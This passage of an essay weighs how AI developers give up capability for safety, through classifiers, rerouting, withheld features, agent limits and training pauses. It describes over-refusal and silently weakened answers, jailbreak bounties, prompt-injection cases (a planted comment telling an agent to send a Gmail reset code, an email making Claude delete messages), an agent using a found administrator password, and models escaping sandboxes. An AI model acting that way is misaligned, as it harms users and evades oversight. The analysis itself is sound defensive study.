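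This choice most hurts security researchers who want to exploit a flaw to show that it is serious, while programmers who only want to find and fix flaws lose little. Most data filters distribute the losses less favourably. Anthropic may also have had reasons besides safety. Willison hoped, apparently half in jest, that the lack of exploitation training would stop the US government from shutting the model down.

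The restraint did not keep the general-access model, Opus 5, far behind for long. ExploitBench measures how far models get towards a working exploit of Chrome's JavaScript engine. In the version that prompts models to keep trying, Mythos Preview scored 9.90 out of 16, and Opus 5 scored 10.14 about three months after Mythos Preview's announcement, with no deliberate cyber training. In AISI's tests, an early version of Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts at the same 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. AISI judged Opus 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 similarly capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once they had a way in.

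## Blocking risky requests or sending them to weaker models

Leaving a skill untrained is not enough, since Opus 5 picked up hacking skills anyway. Developers also limit which requests a model answers, usually with a classifier. How much this hurts legitimate users depends at least as much on how many subjects the developer blocks as on the classifier's accuracy.

### Where to set the threshold

The classifier scores how likely a request, or an answer as the model writes it, is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the request or cuts off the answer. Chatbots usually display an answer while still writing it, so a classifier that checks answers has to work from unfinished text, and the user may have read part of a harmful answer before it is cut off.

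No threshold perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question. A stricter threshold blocks text at a lower score, so it misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 100 of them are attempts to get dangerous help. The error rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Harmless requests refused | Attacks missed per day | False refusals per day |
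|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.05% | 20 | 500 |
| Moderate | 95% | 0.4% | 5 | 4,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 5% | 1 | 50,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the moderate threshold stops 15 more attacks a day and adds 3,500 false refusals, or about 230 for each additional attack stopped. Moving from moderate to strict stops four more attacks a day and adds 46,000 false refusals, or 11,500 for each. Because attacks are rare, most blocked requests are harmless at every setting. Even with the lenient threshold, only 80 of the 580 requests blocked each day are attacks.

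A developer might accept 11,500 false refusals to stop one person getting help with a biological weapon, but not to stop one phishing email. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so developers also look for accounts that repeatedly set off the classifier.

### Constitutional Classifiers

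Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements of this trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals was forbidden. A language model wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the team trained the classifiers on them.

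The researchers made the first version of the safeguards very strict. In a bounty programme, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. Nobody found one. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, a rate they called impractically high.

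For the next version, they described harmless content in more detail and built the classifiers from a smaller, cheaper model. They also set limits on false refusals, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on a public collection of longer conversations, and then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

The classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. Running the system took 23.7% more compute, and refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

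The 0.38 figure understates the burden of broad protection on users, because this version covered only chemical weapons. With the improved method and added rules for biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. False refusals also rose more on chemistry questions than on others, so chemists would have noticed the system more than the average user did.

Anthropic then let the public try to break the system for blocking chemical-weapons requests for a week in February 2025. No one broke it in the first five days, but by the end of the week one of the 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak.

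A year later, a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), sharply reduced the drawbacks. It divided the checking into two stages. The first is a probe, a small calculation on the internal numbers the model has already produced while answering, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that examines the request and answer together. Because a false alarm at the first stage leads only to a closer check, the probe can flag traffic readily without annoying many users.

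Anthropic estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the compute needed for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from about 24% with the earlier system. The team measured refusals in a month-long shadow test, running the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Weapons covered | Traffic refused | Refusals per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | all four kinds | about 44% | 440,000 |
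| Improved version | chemical only | 0.38 points more than without it | 3,800 |
| Improved version | all four kinds | about 1.74% | 17,400 |
| 2026 successor | all four kinds | 0.05% | 500 |

Anthropic says the successor's refusal rate is 87% lower, comparing 0.05% with 0.38%. However, Cunningham and colleagues also list a rate of 0.073% for an earlier-generation system on production traffic, and 0.05% is only about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even less often, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but needed far more compute. The evidence for a reduction in compute is therefore stronger than the evidence for a reduction in false refusals.

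The evidence of better protection is encouraging but thin. Testers found one serious weakness in the successor in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier system. Had the new system been just as weak as the old one, they would have expected to find:

198,000 × 13 ÷ 695,000 ≈ 3.7 weaknesses

They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming that attempts are independent.

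### A narrow target for Claude Opus 4

Between those two studies, Anthropic made classifiers a condition of releasing a product. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company applied ASL-3, a stricter standard from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The standard covers misuse of a model and theft of its weights. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model deployed under it.

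Anthropic says that, to prevent misuse, it used classifiers to block dangerous exchanges as they happened and more powerful ones to search past traffic for jailbreaks. It exempted some vetted users from the blocks. It also paid outsiders to report jailbreaks and prepared to respond quickly to new ones. By launch, outsiders had found one universal jailbreak through the bounty program, which a spokesperson told Time the company had patched (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

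Anthropic deliberately kept the protections narrow. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that the company was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuse. Anthropic wrote that the protections were not meant to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, or to address harms unrelated to these weapons. This narrowness keeps false refusals low because few ordinary users ask about anything close to the target. The deployment was still a sacrifice, since Anthropic had measured the downsides of such classifiers and used them anyway, but the sacrifice was small for most customers.

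### Rerouting at OpenAI

A developer can send a risky request to a weaker model so that the user still gets an answer. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI judged that the model had crossed a new threshold of cyber risk, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company restricted high-risk security uses and did not immediately enable full API access.

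According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, the company might reroute requests to the older GPT-5.2 if they looked like security work. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It does not appear to have published how many users this affected, or how many of the rerouted requests were harmless.

Rerouting a request is less disruptive than refusing it, but harder to notice. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer reported that GPT-5.3-Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. A bug that wrongly flagged users may have caused some of this early rerouting. Users who don't check the logs may blame the new model for the older one's mistakes. A developer that counts only complaints about blocking will underestimate the harm.

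Errors continued after the launch period. Vaughan (2026), who writes about OpenAI's Codex coding tools, describes interruptions between May and July that affected security professionals, engineers who keep online services running, and game designers. On 9 July, an update caused Guardian, a safety component, to treat routine uploads of code to private repositories as attempted data theft. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

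OpenAI warns that it may temporarily revoke access when suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds. If a business that builds on OpenAI's models hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access, so a false alarm can affect people who sent nothing suspicious.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, went to a small group of approved organisations, most of which had been using the earlier Mythos Preview. When a Fable classifier detected a restricted request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the software told the user.

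Anthropic reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the weapons classifiers refused, because a session contains many requests. If every session had 50 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a session rate of 5% would correspond to about 0.1% of requests. In practice, the flags would cluster among people working on restricted subjects, such as a biologist who might have nearly every request rerouted.

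Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it considers probably benign, because this "safety margin" makes a harmful request less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that many of the blocked requests would be harmless, and it blocked almost all biology requests.

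Fable 5 meets the tests for a sacrifice more clearly than most cases. Selected customers were already using the better option, the same model without the blocks. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, gave safety as the reason, and put the restrictions into effect. Scarce computing power probably does not explain them. Until it had more capacity, Anthropic did limit how long subscribers could use Fable 5 without extra charges, but rerouting parts of under 5% of sessions would have saved little, and a shortage would not explain why Anthropic singled out biology and hacking.

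Anthropic had a stronger commercial reason for the safeguards than saving compute. It wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Launching without them meant worse performance in biology than an unrestricted launch would have offered, but it let Anthropic sell the model sooner to customers outside biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this kind. The distillation classifier also protected Anthropic from competitors, although the company defended it on safety grounds, arguing that copied models might be released without adequate safeguards.

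Scores for a later version give a rare measurement of how much the restrictions reduce performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic describes them as the same model apart from the safeguards, so the 5.1-point gap is close to a comparison with and without safeguards, which is missing for Opus 4.7 and Astra. The gap may understate the loss in security work, since most tasks in the average set off no classifier and Mythos 5.1 kept some safeguards. Fable 5.1 still beat Opus 5, at 52.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 37.3%, so Anthropic could give up five points and still sell the highest-scoring model in its comparison.

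### Loosening and tightening after launch

Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Before they returned in July, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

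Anthropic's own tests suggest that this change prevented little harm. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the demonstration. If so, programmers put up with more false alarms mainly so that Anthropic could restore the government's confidence and get the models back into use.

Later changes mostly loosened the restrictions. In August, Anthropic reported that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now answer most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. With Fable 5.1, cyber safeguards in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, intervened about 60% less often per session. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec,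 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before.

A developer can block fewer requests because its classifier has become more accurate or because it has decided to permit more. Both contributed to the 60% reduction, since Anthropic had also begun to let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic continued to redirect requests for exploit development and penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. To separate the two effects, outsiders would need the rates of missed attacks and false refusals on the same set of requests before and after each change.

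Anthropic also planned some restrictions that users would not see. If someone used Fable 5 for certain kinds of AI development, safeguards would make the model less effective without switching to another one, for instance by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions. A customer who receives a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it has no reason to ask for an exemption, and may rely on work that the full model would have done better. Anthropic also linked these safeguards to its ban on using Claude to build competing models, so the motive was partly commercial.

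### What ordinary Astra users give up

OpenAI combined several of these methods when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model to refuse more cyber requests, added classifiers, and set stricter limits for accounts it judged to be higher risk. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that ordinary users could use the model for defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but not to create exploits.

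OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned two days before the release that the safeguards would create more friction than the company ultimately intended. They might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Some interruptions would come from OpenAI's monitoring for misbehaviour by the model itself. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops, which could be expensive for a business that has left an agent running overnight.

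Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would score 100%, and OpenAI's post didn't include how often the two models wrongly refused harmless requests. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from greater caution.

Buyers should also check which version of a model a test score describes. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, but its published exploit results reflect access through a restricted programme, Daybreak Blue. Customers would not get the same ability from the default product.

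### Complaints and verified access

Soon after Fable 5 launched, security workers complained that its safeguards were too broad. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable had rerouted routine work such as incident response and basic forensics. He was one expert describing initial tests, but the work he described is defensive. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions.

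Biologists had particular reason to be frustrated, because Anthropic was advertising abilities it withheld from them. In its launch announcement, the company reported that Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. A gene therapist's requests to Fable 5 for this work would have gone to Opus 4.8 instead, and in August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

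Both companies have responded by offering verified access. They judge the customer as well as the request, so that a hospital laboratory can get an answer that an anonymous account can't.

- OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals can verify their identity, and security teams that need more permissive models can apply to an invitation-only programme. For Astra's advanced cyber abilities, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then expand through Daybreak Blue.
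- Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program first relaxed the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved researchers access to Mythos with looser biology safeguards. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for Mythos through either programme.

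Verifying who a customer is doesn't establish what they intend, and someone could steal or misuse an approved account. Verification also favours established institutions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, which excluded foreign laboratories, even those doing legitimate work.

There is little public evidence on how well these programmes work. Neither company appears to have reported how many applicants it accepts, how long they wait, how often it still blocks approved users' requests, or whether any have misused their access. Anthropic's biology programme started slowly. At Fable 5's launch in June, the company said some researchers would be able to join within weeks. By the time it released Fable 5.1, after the August update, it had enrolled only its first participants.

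## Leaving out features and restricting what agents may do

Besides using classifiers to screen individual requests, a product team has to decide which features to offer at all. If a new feature is useful but risky, the team can ship it, ship it with limits, offer a safer version that users can switch on, or leave it out.

These options reduce performance for different people. Limits hinder users whose work requires something they restrict. An optional safe version hinders and protects only the users who choose it. Leaving a feature out affects everyone who would have used it, including many who would never have encountered the danger. Outsiders can easily check that a feature is missing, but they can seldom tell how much users lose without it, because companies rarely measure this.

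### Naming people in photographs

When OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users ask about images in September 2023, it withheld the underlying model's ability to recognise some people from their pictures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, GPT-4 could recognise prominent people whose pictures appeared often in its training data, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It could not recognise people with few pictures online, which made it much weaker than dedicated face-search systems such as Clearview AI and PimEyes.

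OpenAI trained the released version of GPT-4V to refuse requests to identify people, citing concerns about privacy, privacy law and biased results. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model refused more than 98% of these requests, and its accuracy on them fell to 0%. The refusals covered celebrities and politicians as well as private citizens, and OpenAI left open whether a model should be allowed to recognise even a historical figure such as Alan Turing.

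Blind people had the most to lose from OpenAI's limits on what GPT-4 could say about faces. Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for people with impaired vision, had been testing GPT-4 in its app since March 2023, and 16,000 people were using the test version by September. Many of them wanted to know what the people they met looked like, or what they looked like themselves. Besides declining to name people, OpenAI's software sometimes blurred faces or left them out of descriptions. Be My Eyes called this "frustrating and disappointing" for its users in *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), and stressed that it was not talking about identification. OpenAI could have avoided revealing strangers' names without blurring their faces, although describing faces can still produce biased results. A week later, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a way for the app to describe faces without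 naming anyone.

OpenAI does not appear to have restored the ability to identify people by their faces, though it has become more relaxed about faces in other ways. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, users have been able since October 2026 to upload a selfie to see how clothes would look on them.

This case passes all four tests for a sacrifice. The ability existed, testers had told OpenAI how much they wanted it, OpenAI gave its reasons at the time, and the restriction took effect. But OpenAI also had a legal motive, and fear of lawsuits alone might have been enough to make it restrict the feature. The benefit to the public was also limited while other companies offered better face search. Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* argued that voluntary restraint by large technology companies was not a sustainable solution.

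### Copying voices

In March 2024, OpenAI announced that it would not widely release Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had developed the model in late 2022 and was already using it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. The company was worried about impersonation, particularly in an election year, and urged banks to stop relying on voices to verify customers' identities.

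OpenAI's announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), also describes some of what people would miss. A small group of partners had used Voice Engine to translate videos in the speaker's own voice and to give people who cannot speak a voice that suited them. Doctors used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. The partners kept their access on condition that they got the original speaker's consent and told listeners the voice was artificial.

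OpenAI restricted its Voice Engine model before it could earn any credit for doing so. It wrote in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* that it had launched the model in September 2023 only for ChatGPT's Voice Mode because of the new risks. Companies such as ElevenLabs already sold voice cloning, so OpenAI was giving up an existing market. It was also avoiding the scandal that would have followed if somebody had used its product to fake a politician's voice. OpenAI published no estimate of the lost revenue or of the fraud it expected to prevent.

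OpenAI has since brought back part of the feature. It had named two safeguards that it thought any broad release should have: a check that the speaker had knowingly supplied the recording, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI has since offered custom voices to approved customers, who must submit a recording of the speaker giving consent. This requirement is close to the first safeguard, and approving each customer keeps the release narrow. Ordinary ChatGPT users still choose from a menu of voices, which OpenAI expanded in October 2026.

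### Why agents make the choice harder

Face recognisers and voice cloners do harm only when someone misuses them, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account) can harm its own user even when the only person behaving badly is the author of a web page it reads.

The cause is prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page, file or message to make an agent act against its user's wishes. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the pages it reads as text, and can mistake one for the other. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check their calendar and email and find a restaurant for a group dinner. While looking at restaurants, the agent comes across a malicious comment telling it to find a password reset code in the user's Gmail and send it to another website.

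That theft works only if the agent reads text from strangers, can reach private information, and can send something out. Taking away any one of these abilities prevents it, but these abilities also make the agent useful. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps its user get more done. Training and classifiers can reduce how often attacks succeed without taking any ability away, but attackers can keep looking for wording that gets through, whereas no wording can make an agent leak information it has no access to.

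### ChatGPT agent's missing memory

OpenAI applied this reasoning when it launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The agent could browse the web, run code in a terminal and read from connected services such as Google Drive. ChatGPT already had a memory feature, which keeps details and preferences from earlier conversations so that users don't have to repeat them. OpenAI switched it off for the agent because, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), attackers might use prompt injection to steal what ChatGPT remembered.

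The company's own tests supported the decision. The table gives the share of attacks the model resisted when using its visual browser, alongside the share for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent.

| Type of attack | Operator o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 89% | 95% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
| Making the agent fetch data and then send it out | 75% | 67% |

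ChatGPT agent failed a third of the tests in the last row, more than its predecessor did, although it had access to more tools at once. The tests covered only the model, without OpenAI's monitors and filters, so the finished product should have done better. Still, given these results, OpenAI had good reason to keep a store of personal details out of the agent's reach.

OpenAI restricted the agent in other ways too. Its terminal could download only images, certain datasets and related information. The agent was supposed to ask for confirmation before making a purchase or sending an email, and it did so in 91% of the relevant tests, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate. A "Watch Mode" paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email and banking if the user became inactive or left the conversation. Users lost much of the benefit of having an agent for those tasks, since they had to watch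 it work.

Leaving out memory is one of the clearer examples of a developer knowingly accepting worse performance, though the sacrifice was small. OpenAI already had the feature and gave a specific safety reason for launching the agent without it. The company mostly had commercial reasons to include it, because memory makes a product more convenient and harder to leave, though omitting it may have saved some engineering work before launch. Nobody appears to have measured how much worse the agent was without memory.

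ChatGPT agent is no longer available, but memory has returned in the products that followed it. OpenAI launched its replacement, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026. According to *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026), a reconstruction from the outside, ChatGPT maintains a profile of the user and gives it to the agent at the start of each task. The agent can use the profile but can't change it, and it can search past conversations only through a separate tool. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents with their own memory.

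The arrangement in Work doesn't remove the danger OpenAI described in 2025, because an agent that can read a profile can still be tricked into sending it to someone. Preventing changes to the profile protects against a different attack, in which planted text alters the profile and so affects later tasks. Shlok guessed that OpenAI kept memory separate partly as a guardrail and partly because it already had a memory system serving a billion people. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might revisit the decision, but it does not seem to have published evidence that giving agents access to memory had become safe enough.

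Another restriction on Work ended even sooner. At launch, its cloud browser could open only public pages, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It could not sign in to websites or make payments, and a task stopped if it needed either. About three weeks later, Shlok signed in to Google and found that the next task was still signed in. With this change, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, a second model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing, and the password goes directly to the browser, where the agent can't see it. The agent can still read and do a good deal inside a signed-in account.

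### Claude for Chrome and its blocked sites

Anthropic took a more selective approach with Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's own browser. In August 2025, it began a trial of the extension with 1,000 subscribers. It blocked Claude from financial services and from adult and pirated content, and required the user's permission for risky actions such as publishing or making a purchase.

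Anthropic's announcement, now titled *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, reports results from 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded when Claude was working on its own. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people can't see, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

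An 11.2% attack success rate is very high for software with access to somebody's email, which helps explain why Anthropic kept the trial small. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, praised Anthropic for devoting most of its post to the risks. But two days earlier he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed" and doubted that anyone could build one safely.

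The newest figure is far lower. In its current help pages, Anthropic reports that with Claude Opus 4.8 fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeed, in an internal test that combines techniques known to work. It may not be the same test as in 2025, so dividing one figure by the other would be misleading. Even a rate this low matters at scale:

successful attacks = attacks encountered × success rate

Up to 800 in a million attacks like those in the newer test would succeed against Claude. Anthropic still warns users that the risk is not zero.

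As the measured failure rate fell, Anthropic relaxed the block that most limited Claude's usefulness. Claude now asks for permission before it opens a financial site, while adult and pirated content remain blocked. The change restores help that many people would want, such as with a bank statement, and few customers are likely to miss the sites that are still blocked. But users now have to make a decision that Anthropic used to make for them, and someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may not look closely at the next one. Anthropic's original block was a sacrifice by the four questions, and a reasonable one given the failure rate, but its size is unknown because the company never reported how many tasks the block affected.

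### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI made the safer version of ChatGPT optional with Lockdown Mode, which it introduced for organisations in February 2026 and extended to personal accounts from June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is for people with unusual security needs, such as executives, and that most users don't need it.

Turning on Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT limits or disables live web access, images in answers, the Deep Research feature, Agent Mode, live connections to other services, and file downloads. An attacker could use most of these to steal data. For example, an image can leak information if an attacker gets ChatGPT to load it from an address that contains the user's private text. ChatGPT can still browse, but only through copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, so no request leaves the company's network. As a result, the user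 may get old information or none.

OpenAI calls these restrictions "deterministic" because the software removes the tool, so the model can't use it even if an attack has fooled the model. Anthropic's 0.08%, by contrast, is an average over known attacks, and the rate might be much worse against a new one. But Lockdown Mode lets an organisation's administrators allow particular apps, and actions within those apps, because some people can't do their jobs without them. Each exception may reopen a way for data to get out.

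OpenAI sacrifices little by offering Lockdown Mode, since it still sells the more capable and more exposed product by default. The customers who switch the mode on are the ones who give up features. Making it optional is useful because a journalist protecting a source and a student planning a holiday don't need the same product. But an optional setting relies on people knowing that they are at risk, and those who understand prompt injection least are the least likely to look for it. OpenAI tries to help by putting "Elevated Risk" labels on some features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. It plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has made the feature safe enough for general use.

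### CaMeL: keeping instructions away from data

Lockdown Mode removes tools whether or not a particular task would use them safely. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and ETH Zurich tried to keep the tools and control how information reaches them. They called their design CaMeL and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send the latest sales report to the address in a message from Priya. CaMeL handles this in three steps:

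1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds Priya's message, extracts the address, finds the report and sends it. Because this model never reads the message, nothing in the message can change the plan.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the message and extracts the address. It has no tools, so if the message also contains an order to forward every file to a stranger, the model can't carry it out.
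3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action it checks a set of rules, one of which might be that a report can go only to people who already have permission to read it.

The rules are necessary because an attacker who can't change the plan can still put a false address in the message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an injected prompt can steal data through a plausible email if the agent is allowed to send any at all. A simpler system that only permits or forbids email would let that message through, but CaMeL can block it because the address came from an untrusted source.

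The researchers measured the loss on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as office work, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which would make it more expensive to run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a study of prompt injections that spread between agents, calls the loss "comparatively modest" and CaMeL's security much better than that of three common alternatives.

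The seven-point average understates the problem for some users. CaMeL has to write its plan before it reads anything untrusted, so it performs poorly when the plan depends on what a document contains. "Do what my manager's email asks" is a normal office request, but it is almost exactly what CaMeL is designed to prevent. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the agent keeps stopping to ask for approval and users may start approving requests without reading them.

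The guarantee also does not cover everything. CaMeL restricts an agent's actions, but a malicious page can still make the agent produce a false summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises CaMeL for writing its plans in a restricted form of Python, because features of that language make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

Google does not appear to have put the full CaMeL design into a product. In December 2025, it wrote that one safeguard in Chrome's browser agent drew partly on CaMeL. That safeguard is a model that checks proposed actions without seeing the contents of web pages. Because the 77% and 84% figures come from the same tasks, they are among the best measurements of how much performance a safer agent would give up. No developer has yet accepted that loss across a whole product. CaMeL shows that companies that shipped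 less protected agents had a more conservative option.

### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models that would deliberately make some agents less successful. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model would have to accept being shut down, and would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

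An agent assigned to update a customer database might find that its account lacks permission, then come across an administrator's password in an old file. It could complete the task by using the password, but Microsoft's draft would require it to stop and report that it could not do the work. On a benchmark that counts only finished tasks, it would score lower than an agent that used the password.

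Customers might not regard this as worse performance. Most companies don't want software that borrows passwords, so in many cases the obedient agent is the better product. It would be worse when the rule is badly written or out of date and a sensible employee would have found a harmless way round it.

The draft is a promise, and Microsoft has not yet given up any performance to keep it. The company was not using the code in training when it published the draft, and it intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. As with Suleyman's promise to give up some capability, outsiders can check later whether Microsoft kept its word. The most useful evidence would be the share of tasks a model fails because it was trained on the code, judged against the same model trained without it, and whether Microsoft keeps the rule if a rival's agent finishes more work.

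## Delaying or cancelling models and pausing training

Restrictions on features and agents still leave customers with a working product, but a developer can also delay a better model or decide never to release it. It then loses sales and perhaps its lead over rivals. If it pauses training, it also loses computing time.

### Where a developer can stop

A company loses least by stopping before a large training run begins, because it can use its chips for other work and mainly loses time. But it doesn't yet have a model to test, so it has to predict from smaller models how capable the new one will be, and judge whether its safeguards could contain a model that capable. If the forecast is wrong, the company may hold back a harmless model or start a dangerous run.

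Once a run is under way, developers save copies of the model at intervals, so they can pause and later continue from the last copy. A pause therefore wastes little of the work already done, but the hardware may stand idle. For a company with 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each (invented figures), two idle weeks would cost:

100,000 × $2 × 24 hours × 14 days = $67.2 million

A pause loses less if the chips can do other work in the meantime. Abandoning a run loses more, because the company also loses the compute it has already used on the model. But the company has better evidence than it had before the run, because it can test saved copies of the model and examine what the model did during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.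 Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI called that standard aspirational.

A company can also finish a model and keep its own staff from using it. This has become a larger sacrifice as AI does more of the work of building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and run more experiments than before. Before giving staff access, the company needs evidence that the model will follow its instructions when it can act on real systems, and tests provide only part of that evidence. OpenAI says it found problems with one model only after a limited, monitored deployment had begun. It paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored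 access.

A developer knows the most about its model just before release, when it can test the finished system and let outsiders examine it. By then, it has also spent the most on the model, and some of the dangers may already have occurred. Cancelling the launch does not help if the model has already broken out of a test environment or a thief has copied its weights.

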